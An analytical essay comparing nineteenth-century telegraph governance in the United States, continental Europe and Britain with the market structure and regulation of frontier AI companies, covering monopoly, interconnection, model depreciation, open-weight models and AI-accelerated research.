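# How States Governed the Telegraph, and What That Suggests for Frontier AI

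## The telegraph and how it became a monopoly

The electric telegraph sent text over a wire as pulses of current. It came into commercial use in Britain and the United States in the late 1830s and the 1840s, and for decades it was the main way to get news between cities faster than a train could carry it. Merchants, railways, newspapers and armies came to depend on it. Governments had to decide who should own the wires, who could read the messages and who could stop them. Between the 1830s and the 1920s they tried state ownership, competition law, duties on private companies, wartime seizure, licences for undersea cables, secrecy rules and a treaty. The results of these policies are now known, and governments face some of the same choices about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them.

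### Sending a message

A telegraph line needed a wire, a battery and an instrument at each end. The sending operator closed and opened the circuit. At the other end, the current ran through a coil around a piece of soft iron, which was magnetic only while the current flowed. The magnet controlled a marker that recorded the sender's pattern on a moving strip of paper, many miles away.

Samuel Morse, the painter and professor behind the American telegraph, at first gave each word a number, which the receiving clerk looked up in a dictionary. In a specimen from September 1837, 215 stood for "successful". By 1842 he had moved to an alphabet that an operator could learn with little practice. That year he expected a speed of 12 signs a minute. His assistant Alfred Vail, who printed the early documents in *The American Electro Magnetic Telegraph* (1847), gave the speed in 1845 as 98 signs a minute.

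Customers wrote out their messages at a telegraph office and paid by length and distance. Ten words from New York to Chicago cost $1.55 in 1850, according to the economic historian Tomas Nonnenmacher. One operator keyed the message, another at the far end took it down, and a messenger delivered it. If the destination lay beyond the end of the line, someone at the junction had to copy the message and key it again on the next wire. A single, badly insulated line carried 36,980 words in two days, or about 1,849 ten-word messages a day, according to a report from Cleveland in Laurence Turnbull's *The Electro Magnetic Telegraph* (1853). Eight years earlier, a hundred words had counted as a good day's work for an operator.

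### Why governments thought of it as theirs

States ran telegraphs before there were electric ones. In 1791 the Frenchman Claude Chappe sent a message ten miles using panels, a telescope, a clock and a codebook, and by 1799 his towers with movable arms stood across France. The towers carried official messages and were useless at night and in fog. When a private company tried to set up towers in 1837, the French parliament outlawed any telegraph without government authorisation. France therefore had a state monopoly before it had electric wires, as the history *One System, Universal Service?* points out. In an 1842 letter to a congressman, Morse compared the European arrangement to a post office that forbade private letters.

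American politicians thought of defence too. In December 1842 the House Committee on Commerce wrote that the telegraph could carry news of hostile fleets to every part of the country at once and bring orders back the same way. But commerce soon supplied most of the traffic. Morse's example was a New York merchant's order to an agent in New Orleans for 25 bales of cotton and 300 barrels of pork. The order came to 36 signs and would take three minutes to send, while the same business took four or five weeks by mail. The telegraph also linked markets more closely. In 1846 wheat and corn prices in Buffalo lagged four days behind New York's, but in 1848, with a wire between the two cities, they moved together.

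American railways began using the telegraph in 1851, mostly so that trains running in both directions could share one track without colliding. Nonnenmacher cites an estimate that laying a second track everywhere would have cost $957 million in 1893, nearly eight times the book capital of the largest telegraph company. Newspapers wanted the telegraph for political news. When word reached Washington by telegraph in May 1844 that the Democrats in Baltimore had nominated James K. Polk for president, a crowd of perhaps a thousand cheered outside the Capitol, according to the US Senate's historical account, *May 24, 1844*. During the Civil War, the military took control of a considerable part of at least one company's lines.

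### Morse's warning to Congress

In February 1837 the Treasury secretary, Levi Woodbury, asked for proposals for a national telegraph. As the historian Richard R. John relates in *The Selling of Samuel Morse*, Woodbury got eighteen replies, and all but Morse's assumed towers with people signalling to one another. On 15 February 1838 Morse wrote to Francis O. J. Smith, chairman of the House Committee on Commerce, asking for a trial over a hundred miles. He also warned that if the trial succeeded, a "company of speculators" with a monopoly might enrich itself by bankrupting thousands, and a government monopoly might do "vast mischief to the republic".

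Morse's remedy was for the government to hold the sole right to the telegraph and to license any person or company that applied to build a line between any two points, for a fee and on whatever conditions it chose. He expected general competition to follow. The government would also keep a line of its own for its officers, so that it would neither need a company's permission to send a message nor have to interrupt the public's traffic.

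This is a better design than either monopoly. Speculators would face rivals and licence conditions, and officials with their own wire would have less excuse for commandeering someone else's. But the government would both issue licences and run its own line, and Morse's letter included no safeguard against it refusing licences or setting conditions that favoured that line. Morse also didn't explain how a message would pass from one licensee's wire to another's, which would have been needed often with licences between "any two points".

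Morse also had a financial interest in the advice he gave. He wanted Congress to buy his patent, and in the same letter he promised to offer it to the government before anyone else. Smith, who received the letter, became his business partner. Smith's committee reported in April 1838 that an invention with so much power to help or harm belonged under federal control, and that nobody else should have the right to regulate it. The committee repeated Morse's fear of abuse but largely left out his fear of the government.

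Congress did nothing that session. The committee's report of December 1842 added an argument about timing, which seems to me the best one in the file. The members wrote that if a private company monopolised the telegraph, the government could not stop it from damaging the Post Office without violating the rights of the inventor and the stockholders. Control would be easy before anyone had invested but very hard to justify afterwards.

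### The $30,000 line

The committee asked for $30,000 to build a test line. On the House floor, one member proposed a telegraph to the moon, and 22 voted to add money for the study of Millerism, a fringe religious movement. The bill passed the House by six votes, according to the Washington broadcaster WETA's *What Hath God Wrought* (2024), and the Senate approved it on the last day of the session in March 1843. Morse used the money to build a line of about 40 miles between Washington and Baltimore, and on 24 May 1844 he sent its first message, "What hath God wrought".

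Congress then put the line under the Post Office, which opened it to the paying public on 1 April 1845. In six months the line cost more than $3,000 to run and took in a few hundred, according to *Cave Johnson* (2026), a profile of the postmaster general of the day by the US Postal Service's historian. Johnson told Congress that the telegraph was too powerful to leave safely in private hands. But when Morse offered to sell it to the government for $100,000 at the end of 1845, Johnson replied that no rate of postage would make its revenue cover its costs, and the government refused the offer, according to the Postal Service's *Telegraph* (2008). The Democrats then in power also distrusted federal spending on public works, which they thought bred favouritism and corruption.

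The trial was a very poor test of the telegraph. Washington and Baltimore already had excellent mail, and few people would pay extra to save a few hours. Morse and Smith asked Congress for money to extend the line to New York, where it could have been expected to do better, but Congress refused in both June 1844 and February 1845. Congress was judging a single link, while the value of a telegraph lay mostly in having many. Economists call this a network effect, in which a service becomes more valuable to each user as more users join. Johnson handed the running of the line to Morse's associates in exchange for the profits, and then to the Magnetic Telegraph Company, the first private telegraph company. The government was out of the business by March 1847.

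### From 75 companies to one

Morse hired a former postmaster general, Amos Kendall, to sell the patent to private investors. Kendall failed to raise money for a single national system, so he sold rights route by route. He and Smith then fell out, and the partners divided the country, with Smith taking New England, New York and the upper Midwest. Meanwhile, Royal House brought out a rival printing telegraph with a keyboard, and Alexander Bain brought out one that marked chemically treated paper. With either machine, a company could build beside a Morse line without a Morse licence, at some legal risk.

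Investors were easily persuaded. Lester Lindley's *Norvin Green and the Telegraph Consolidation Movement* (1974), based largely on the letters of a Kentucky telegraph president, describes an early prospectus that advertised dividends of 30 to 91 percent. In 1851 the Census Bureau counted 75 companies with 21,147 miles of wire. Ten firms ran lines into New York City. Four competed between New York and Buffalo, and rates on that route fell by more than half.

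Customers on such routes benefited from this, but many of the companies did not. Two lines competed for traffic between Louisville and New Orleans, which had barely enough for one. By May 1850 one of them, the People's Telegraph Company, owed $90,000, and at some of its offices, according to one contemporary, "the sheriff held the key". The two companies merged in 1853. Under Norvin Green, the president whose letters Lindley used, the merged company rebuilt its lines and paid a dividend within a year.

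Long-distance customers had a different complaint, because a message from Boston to St. Louis could pass over the wires of five firms, with an operator copying it out at each junction. The companies did not share a set of abbreviations. If the message arrived late, garbled or not at all, neither the sender nor the company that had taken the money could tell where it had gone wrong, and each firm could blame the next. Most messages were business orders, so a wrong one was often worse than none. Pricing was awkward too. *The proposed union of the telegraph and postal systems*, published in 1869 by Western Union, the company that eventually won, describes the old tariffs as "added and dovetailed" whenever a telegram crossed between companies. Western Union was defending itself against a federal takeover bill, so the source is not neutral, but Green's letters and the trade press of the 1850s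 support the description.

Customers needed interconnection, in which one network accepts and passes on another's messages, with someone answerable for the result. The companies tried to arrange this themselves. In March 1853 a group of them formed the American Telegraph Confederation to agree on common methods, and they named the lack of responsibility for lost messages as the greatest evil of the business. But the Confederation's resolutions were not binding, and it admitted only companies that used Morse's system. Western Union, which used House's machine, saw the Confederation as a plot against it.

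After that the industry consolidated by stages:

- By about 1852 the main lines had bought up most of the small feeder lines. The courts had held that Bain's machine infringed Morse's patent, and the Bain companies merged with Morse companies.
- In 1857 the six largest regional firms signed a pooling agreement, the "Treaty of Six Nations". Each got a territory, and the others promised not to build in it. By 1861 a press account, reprinted in *History of the Pacific Telegraph, 1861*, listed eight "Nations".
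- The treaty did not keep the peace. In the year of signing, the American Telegraph Company set out to control the Atlantic seaboard, and Western Union had national ambitions of its own. In 1859 Green called telegraph stock "the meanest property in the world".
- Over the following years Western Union and American swallowed most of the other signatories. A newcomer, the United States Telegraph Company, formed in August 1864 by combining small independents, and it expanded fast.
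- In January 1866 Green's company joined American. Within about three months the United States company, which its own president said he had found it impossible to make a success, joined Western Union. By the middle of the year Western Union and American had merged too.

The combined company had over 90 percent of the market. Joshua Wolff's *The Telegraph Act of 1866* describes it as a monopoly on a scale the United States had never seen.

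### Was it efficiency or market power?

Nonnenmacher argues that mergers both made the telegraph more efficient and reduced competition, and that the effects depended on which firms merged. When companies whose lines met end to end merged, one firm became responsible for a message's whole journey, and operators took more care. Merging companies with parallel lines saved the cost of a duplicate line, but it also removed the rival that had been holding prices down.

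George Prescott, a telegraph superintendent, estimated in 1859 that an ordinary one-wire line cost $61.80 a mile to build and that each additional wire cost $32.80. At those prices, two rival lines would cost $123.60 a mile, while one line with two wires would cost $94.60. This saving is the basic case for a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. The case is weaker than these figures suggest, because poles and wire were only part of the cost. Western Union itself described labour as the principal expense of operating a telegraph in a pamphlet, and ten thousand messages need roughly the same amount of keying whether one company handles them or three do.

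The network effect is an even weaker argument for a single owner. Twenty telegraph offices on one network make 190 possible pairs of correspondents, while two separate networks of ten make only 90. If the two networks exchange messages, all 190 pairs can correspond again, even if the networks have different owners.

In the treaty of 1857, six companies promised to stay out of each other's territory. They did not need that promise to pass messages along reliably, since they could have agreed only on abbreviations, prices and liability. Green was frank about his aims in his letters. According to Lindley, his chief concern in the 1866 negotiations was getting his stockholders a fair share of the new company, rather than the pros and cons of consolidation. Afterwards his wife wrote to their children that "your Pa has made a large sum of money by the operation".

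I suspect that efficiency explains why the patchwork of companies in 1851 could not last, and that market power explains why it ended in one company instead of several connected ones, but the evidence doesn't settle this. Voluntary cooperation failed in 1853 because nobody had to comply, so we don't know whether a binding duty to exchange messages, with clear liability for errors, would have kept the separate companies alive. Prices don't settle the question either, since Western Union's rates fell for the rest of the century while its profits stayed high.

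### Where the wires ended up

Governments on the European continent generally built and ran the telegraph themselves, usually through the post office. Britain left it to private companies for some decades, then bought them out. By the early twentieth century the United States was almost alone in not running its telegraph under a postal ministry, as Janson and Yoo note in *The Wires Go to War* (2013). Private companies with British and American capital laid the undersea cables, which came ashore in countries whose governments did not own them.

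The United States ended up with the private monopoly Morse had warned about, although he came to hold a stake in it. Western Union boasted that in 1866 the country had 4,126 telegraph offices against 6,450 in all of Europe, which had roughly nine times the population. The company chose that comparison while fighting a takeover bill, but it at least suggests that private ownership had not left the country short of telegraph lines.

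Morse's two fears in 1838 make a fair test for any of these arrangements. To pass, an arrangement had to stop the company or department running the wires from overcharging, neglecting or shutting out the people who relied on them, and stop officials from reading, blocking or seizing messages whenever it suited them. In the United States in 1866, very little restrained Western Union. Congress had declined to own the telegraph, but that had not stopped the army from interfering with it during the Civil War.

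## How far frontier AI resembles a telegraph network

After the mergers of 1866, a law about the American telegraph in practice governed one company, whose poles and wires would stay in place for years. Frontier AI fits that description badly. Whether a telegraph rule can work on AI companies depends on which feature of the telegraph made it work, and seven features account for most of the difference between the telegraph and frontier AI.

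| Feature | American telegraph after 1866 | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading suppliers | One company | Several American companies, with Chinese ones some months behind |
| Fixed cost | Poles, wire and offices on every route | Research, training and data centres |
| Interconnection | Essential, since a message had to reach the other end | Hardly needed |
| Switching supplier | Impossible where one company had the only office | Easy for simple uses, months of work for some customised ones |
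| Life of the asset | Decades | Months for a model, years for the chips that run it |
| Land and territory | Every mile of line needed permission | Data centres need land and power, but a model is a file |
| Carrying or acting | Carried what the sender wrote | Writes, decides and carries out tasks |

### The number of suppliers

In December 2026 the strongest models on public sale come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The gaps between the leaders have been small. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. It placed model capability and benchmark difficulty on one scale, where a model should score 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year, and the top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other.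 At that pace, the tenth model was a little over four months behind the first.

A single number can obscure some specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that involved images, so a company can lead in one line of work and trail in another. Customers haven't settled on one company either. In May 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) estimated that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. By contrast, a challenger to Western Union had to put up a line on each route before it could take any customers there.

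Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu come next. They publish many of their models as open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and run the model on their own computers. The usual estimate puts them about six months behind the American leaders. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argued that this estimate no longer holds in cybersecurity. It cited an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees want Congress to act against Chinese models, so they have a reason to stress how good the models are. Even if they are right, a lag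 of about five months in one field is close to the usual estimate.

### How much of the cost is fixed

The case for a natural monopoly depends on how much of the cost stays the same regardless of the number of customers. AI companies have large fixed costs. Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power and had raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company owes money for this computing power while its customers can leave at any time.

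But a large part of that computing power is used to answer customers' questions, and the amount needed grows with the number of questions, much as the work of keying grew with the number of telegrams. Two companies that each serve half the market together need about as much computing for this as one company serving all of it, though they duplicate research and training.

Training runs are also smaller than outsiders had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He credits most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, a level of ability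 that takes 10^26 operations to reach today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after.

These improvements make last year's frontier cheap to reach, a saving that telegraph builders never had. This year's frontier remains expensive because the leading developers use the same improvements to go further with the same budget. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

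### Interconnection, switching and the free substitute

The telegraph's network effect has no close counterpart in AI. Someone who asks a model to check a contract gets the same answer whether or not anyone else uses that model, and two firms with different AI suppliers can still email each other. Size does help AI companies, though. Todd describes a flywheel in which revenue buys computing power, which improves the models and brings in more revenue. Requiring companies to exchange traffic would not reduce that advantage. Interconnection might matter more if AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, come to deal mostly with other companies' agents.

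An AI customer that only sends questions and receives answers can send its next question to another supplier, but one that has adapted a model to its own records and built tools around it has more to redo if it switches. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, writes that the House committees warned that removing Chinese models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In their foreword, however, the two chairmen attribute that time and expense to earlier foreign technology such as Huawei's network equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion program to remove. They estimate that replacing an AI model can take months. They worry more that someone can download a model, rename it and build it into another product, so that the buyer never learns where it came from.

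Open-weight models let customers stop depending on their supplier, which telegraph users could never do. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of the committees' findings, reports that Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States, and that one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Airbnb had not paid or kept a contract with a Chinese developer. Alibaba can't raise the price of the copy Airbnb already has, or switch it off. Even radio, which later competed with undersea cables, left customers dependent on whoever ran the stations.

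Open-weight models offer only a limited exit, because someone has to make the next version. According to the House committees, the Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support, new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The committees also cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used fake accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. To the extent that such copying explains Chinese progress, open-weight developers can follow the leaders closely but will find it harder to overtake them, and they depend on the leaders continuing to sell access to their best models.

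### Payback on a line and on a model

At George Prescott's 1859 price of $61.80 a mile, a 500-mile telegraph line would have cost $30,900. If it cleared $6,180 a year after wages and repairs and lasted twenty years, it would have paid for itself in five years, ignoring interest, and earned money for another fifteen.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop (a round figure for illustration) and earns at the same rate, a fifth of its cost each year. If a better model replaces it after twelve months, it will have earned $200 million and lost $800 million. To break even in that time, it would have to clear about $83 million a month, or about $167 million a month if a rival's model displaced it after six months. Over twenty years, it would have to clear only about $4 million a month.

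This overstates how quickly a model loses value, because companies keep selling old models at lower prices and reuse data, code and methods in new ones. If half of the billion dollars carried over to the successor, the company would still need about $42 million a month, ten times the twenty-year figure.

A year is, if anything, too long an assumption. Schneier and Sanders write in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that frontier models depreciate within months. OpenAI has published measurements of 13 models that it trained after GPT-3.5, which came out in 2022, or about one model every four months. The measurements record how well each model predicts text before the later stages of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that models have improved on this measure about seven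 times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 through 2025.

A commission that spent two years settling a fair rate for a telegraph line would have had eighteen years left to apply it, but one that spent two years on an AI model would be ruling on something few people still used. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that companies update models almost weekly and concludes that governments should regulate the company, including the models it uses only internally. Rules tied to a model's size also go out of date quickly. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, which would have missed most of the Claude models of 2026.

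A government that bought a telegraph line got decades of service from it, whereas one that bought an AI model would own an outdated model within a year or so unless it also paid for the researchers and computing power to make the next one. This is a problem for any plan for public ownership of AI based on a one-time purchase.

The short life of models gives governments more than one chance to regulate them. In 1842 the House Committee on Commerce warned that control would be hard to justify once investors had put their money into the telegraph. But AI companies spend afresh on each generation of models, so a rule that applies to models trained from next year onwards takes little from the people who paid for this year's. Regulators don't get the same chance with data centres, because companies have signed for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing years ahead.

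### Territory, and a product that acts

A telegraph company needed permission for every mile of its line, and a government could refuse permission, cut the wire or station an officer in the telegraph office. An open-weight model can spread without giving a government any of these opportunities to intervene. Airbnb uses Alibaba's model in the United States without a connection to China, and customs officers would have had no shipment to stop. The House committees say that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model with a few thousand dollars of computing. Closed models, such as those Anthropic and OpenAI sell, are easier for governments to regulate because they run in data centres that the company controls or rents. A government with authority over the company or the building can have the service switched off.

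The telegraph also left the decisions to people. When Morse's New York merchant ordered pork from New Orleans, the telegraph carried the order, and a human agent there chose the seller and agreed the price. An AI agent could do all three. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) likewise distinguishes AI from the older networks because AI generates decisions, content and, increasingly, actions.

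This changes who is at fault when something goes wrong. A telegraph company could garble a message, but the sender was responsible for what the message ordered. With an AI agent, the customer may give a clear, harmless instruction and the system may cause harm in carrying it out. Zhipu's attack-building model is a starker case, because the concern is what it can do for anyone who asks. Rules that treat the supplier as a neutral carrier do little to address either problem.

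### Is AI heading for monopoly?

The argument that frontier AI resembles a telegraph network starts with computing power and ends with AI doing the research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research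 right now*, 2026).

If one company doubled its pace of progress and its rivals did not, it would gain 1.1 units in a year on Ho and colleagues' scale while they gained 0.55. The gap would grow by 0.55 units, nearly three times the spread between the first and tenth models in late 2025. If better models then sped up the research again, the lead would keep growing. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not "close the loop", meaning get AI to improve AI.

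A company can also keep its best models to itself. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic has three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2, the best Anthropic has released. Rivals can't copy the outputs of a model that nobody outside the company can use, so they lose one of the main ways they have kept up.

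The argument against monopoly is that the leader isn't the only company accelerating. OpenAI's measurements show its own models improving much faster since early 2026, and if several companies speed up together, one may not pull ahead of the rest. The estimate for Anthropic is also uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't narrow the estimate.

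Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's speed-up after counting the extra computing power the company gave its researchers. He models the speed of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI and compute is the computing power for running experiments. In this model, doubling labour alone raises the speed by about 46 percent, while doubling both inputs doubles it. A rival with equally good researchers and a quarter of the compute would progress at about 54 percent of the leader's speed.

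An AI system's ideas still need testing on expensive machines, which supports both sides of the argument. A clever system can't pull far ahead of its rivals on its own, but the richest company has a lasting advantage unless others can buy as much computing power, which several can so far.

On the evidence up to December 2026, a small group of leading companies looks more likely than a monopoly. Their customers can leave, their rivals are only months behind, and cheap substitutes hold down their prices. Wrongly ruling out a monopoly would still be the more worrying mistake, because the lead that matters most would first appear in unreleased models. A regulator who compared only released models could miss it for months.

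### The layer most like a wire

The AI industry's main layers are chips, cloud computing and models. Cloud computing, the renting out of data centres, looks most like a telegraph network. Data centres need land, power and local permission, and each stays within one government's reach. Their owners invest years ahead and can cut off tenants. Schneier and Sanders propose running this layer like a public electricity or water utility.

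Chips are a different kind of bottleneck. A few companies design and make the most advanced ones, and they could keep a newcomer out by refusing to sell, much as Morse's patent did. But once a buyer has a chip, no traffic has to pass through its maker. Models are the layer least like telegraph wires, because people can copy them and companies replace them within months.

When one telegraph line could carry all the traffic between two towns, a second was mostly waste, but a second data centre adds computing power that somebody can use. This weakens the argument for having only one owner, even for data centres.

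People also disagree about how much a government could achieve by controlling this layer. Tadepalli thinks his result favours rules that restrict computing for research. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, draws nearly the opposite lesson from Kaplan's disclosure. If leading models need so few operations, computers too small to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models. Both can be right, because limits on large data centres could slow the leaders, whose research uses far more computing than any single training run, and still do little about followers who arrive later with better algorithms.

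Some companies also own more than one layer. Google designs chips, rents out data centres and sells models, and it supplies computing to Anthropic while competing with it. A rule about who may rent a data centre, and on what terms, would therefore affect who can keep competing to build models.

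## State ownership through the post office

Most governments on the European continent had built their own telegraphs, but Britain had to buy one from private companies, at a price that the chancellor of the exchequer disowned while the bill was still before Parliament. Britain is the closer precedent for frontier AI, since private companies already own the leading models. The officials who planned the purchase justified it by citing the continental telegraphs, but they misread that evidence.

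### The continental telegraphs

France banned unauthorised telegraphs in 1837, and the ban also covered electric lines when they were introduced. At first these lines carried only official messages. A law of November 1850 opened them to private senders, who had to prove their identity, and let officials refuse messages on grounds of public order. In Prussia, ministers in Berlin wanted quick news of the German national parliament sitting in Frankfurt, and the country's first long line, finished in 1849, connected the two cities. Prussia opened its lines to the public the same year. Both countries had been shaken by revolutions in 1848, and both governments put their own use of the telegraph ahead of that of paying customers.

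Official use stayed heavy in France. The American economist Hugo Meyer (1907), in *The British State Telegraphs*, reports that officials there sent 568,647 free messages in 1865, equal to 23 percent of the number the public paid for. The count for 1867 was only 168,999, so the definition of official business must have been loose. In Britain after 1870, the government's own telegrams were worth less than 2 percent of what the public paid. Meyer opposed public ownership and thought the French total unreasonable, but heavy official use is also consistent with the government having built the network for itself.

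The Electric Telegraph Company, Britain's first telegraph company, held a concession for all of Belgium and opened a line between Brussels and Antwerp in 1846. The line lost money, and in 1847 the company declined to extend it towards France. The Belgian state opened its own telegraph in 1850, and Switzerland followed in 1852. Both countries attached the telegraph to the post office and cut rates so that ordinary people would use it. Nearly 59 percent of Belgian telegrams eventually concerned personal business and family affairs.

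Messages between foreign countries produced the profits that made these networks look like proof that a cheap state telegraph could pay for itself. Belgium's network earned 36.8 percent a year on its cost from 1850 to 1856. Belgian operators only had to pass along a message from Germany to England, whereas a domestic message needed a clerk to accept it and a messenger to deliver it. In 1866 a message in transit cost the Belgian state 7.2 cents and earned it 28.6, while a domestic one cost 18 cents and earned 11.8, so the profit on one transit message covered the loss on three domestic ones. Belgium cut its domestic rate from 30 cents to 20 in 1863 and to 10 at the end of 1865, and its annual return fell to 2.8 percent. Switzerland halved its domestic rate in 1868, after which traffic doubled and costs more than doubled.

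### The case against the British companies

In Britain, merchants were the first to complain about the telegraph companies. In 1856 the chambers of commerce, led by Edinburgh's, began campaigning for the government to buy the companies. They objected to high charges, delays, offices that were far from the business district and closed for much of the day, and the number of towns with no office at all.

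In 1865 the three large telegraph companies strengthened the campaign for state ownership by agreeing on a common tariff of one shilling (24 cents) up to 100 miles, one and sixpence up to 200, and two shillings beyond that. One of them, the United Kingdom Electric Telegraph Company, had charged a flat shilling for twenty words between the big cities since 1861, and its rivals had matched the rate on those routes. The company had paid no dividend in those four years. Newspapers had a separate complaint. The companies ran a press bureau that collected, edited and sold the news, and editors wanted to choose their own.

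In September 1865 the postmaster general asked Frank Scudamore, a senior Post Office official, whether the department could run the telegraph better than the private companies. Scudamore reported in July 1866 that it could. He argued that lower prices increased traffic, citing Belgium, where a one-third rate cut in 1863 had brought 80 percent more telegrams. The Post Office already had buildings and staff all over the country, so it could open an office for every 6,000 people, while the companies had one for every 13,000. He blamed the companies for the public not sending millions of messages such as "I shall not be home to dinner".

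His best-known figures compared telegrams with letters. Belgians sent one telegram for every 37 letters, the Swiss one for every 69 and the British one for every 121. Meyer points out that the British wrote 25 letters a head each year, the Swiss 10 and the Belgians 5. The gap was much smaller relative to population, with one telegram for every 5.3 people in Britain, 4.25 in Belgium and 3.75 in Switzerland.

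Scudamore also blamed wasteful competition, though he could identify only about 2,000 redundant miles of line out of some 16,000. *Competition, Co-operation and Nationalisation in the Nineteenth Century Telegraph System* (Foreman-Peck 2018, first published in 1989) supports him on this point. It finds that rival offices clustered together and handled few messages each, and that the companies' price cartel was less efficient than a merger would have been.

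The companies proposed merging into a single private company, with maximum prices fixed by Parliament and a limit on dividends that it could exceed only if it cut its charges at the same time. Some gas and water companies already worked under similar rules. This was a serious alternative to state ownership, and the weakest part of Scudamore's case is that he never showed why it would fail. He also proposed buying the inland network while most overseas cables stayed in private hands, so the Post Office would have no equivalent of Belgium's transit traffic to make up for losses at home.

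### Twenty years' profits

The Disraeli government introduced its purchase bill on 1 April 1868, with a general election due that year and both parties already committed to the idea. It first offered the companies the money they had invested, about $11.5 million, with allowances for future profits and for being forced to sell. They refused, citing an 1844 law that promised railways up to 25 years' profits if the state bought them. They also refused an offer of the highest recent price of their shares plus an allowance. They accepted twenty times their net profit for the year ending 30 June 1868.

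The compensation was generous. Shares in the largest company, the Electric and International, had never sold for more than 14 times the yearly dividend until investors began to bet on a government purchase. At that multiple, a 10 percent dividend on $5.85 million of paid-up capital made the company worth about $8.2 million, but it received $14.7 million.

The formula also rewarded the companies for neglect. Foreman-Peck attributes part of their higher profits to lower spending on maintenance and to a halt in expansion after 1866, when the debate over nationalisation began. Under a multiple of twenty, each dollar of maintenance a company skipped in the final year could add twenty dollars to its price. BT Archives' *Private Telegraph Companies* (2010) notes later criticism that Parliament had accepted the formula before anyone knew the profit figure. The Post Office later spent more than $2.5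 million repairing the wear of 1868 and 1869, although Meyer says the price had allowed for it.

Scudamore defended the terms by arguing that delay would cost more. If a company made a profit of $100 this year and its profits grew by 10 percent a year, buying it now for twenty years' profit would cost $2,000. Waiting one year and paying nineteen years' profit would cost $2,090, and waiting four years and paying sixteen years' profit would cost about $2,340. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument depends on the growth lasting and on the companies being owed a high multiple of their profits.

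Parliament heard little of the case against the bill. Between 25 and 30 interests had petitioned against it, but the government came to terms with nearly all of them while a select committee was examining it. George Goschen, a banker on the committee, complained that no opposing lawyer was left to question the witnesses, so he and another member had to do it themselves. The finance officer who vouched for the estimate of the railways' claims had spent two or three days on it.

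The Telegraph Act of 1868 became law on 31 July and gave the postmaster general the right to buy the telegraph companies. A second act, of 9 August 1869, funded the purchase and gave the Post Office a monopoly of inland telegraphy. Scudamore had told Parliament in 1868 that the state should not have a monopoly. A year later he argued that the Post Office needed one, because it would run unprofitable rural lines and a new company could take "the very cream of the business" between the cities. Robert Lowe, the new chancellor, said he washed his hands of the "immense price" but thought the monopoly essential.

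The transfer took place on 5 February 1870, according to BT Archives, which holds the companies' records. Accounts that give 1 January are repeating the scheduled date.

### The railways and the final bill

Most telegraph poles stood on railway land, where the companies had wayleaves, or rights to run wires over someone else's property. The leases had an average of nearly 24 years left. When a lease ended, the railway could demand a higher rent, or order the poles off its land and go into the telegraph business itself. Lawyers called these future powers reversionary rights. A government that bought only the companies would have had far more to lose when the leases ended and the railways could use these powers against it.

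Scudamore admitted that he did not know the terms of the leases when the bill had its second reading. The government agreed to buy the railways' rights at a price that arbitrators would set later. George Leeman, a member of Parliament with twenty years in the railway business, warned that the cost estimate was far too low. The last claims were settled in 1879.

| | Estimate in 1869 | Final cost |
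|---|---|---|
| Telegraph companies | $28.6 million | $29.2 million |
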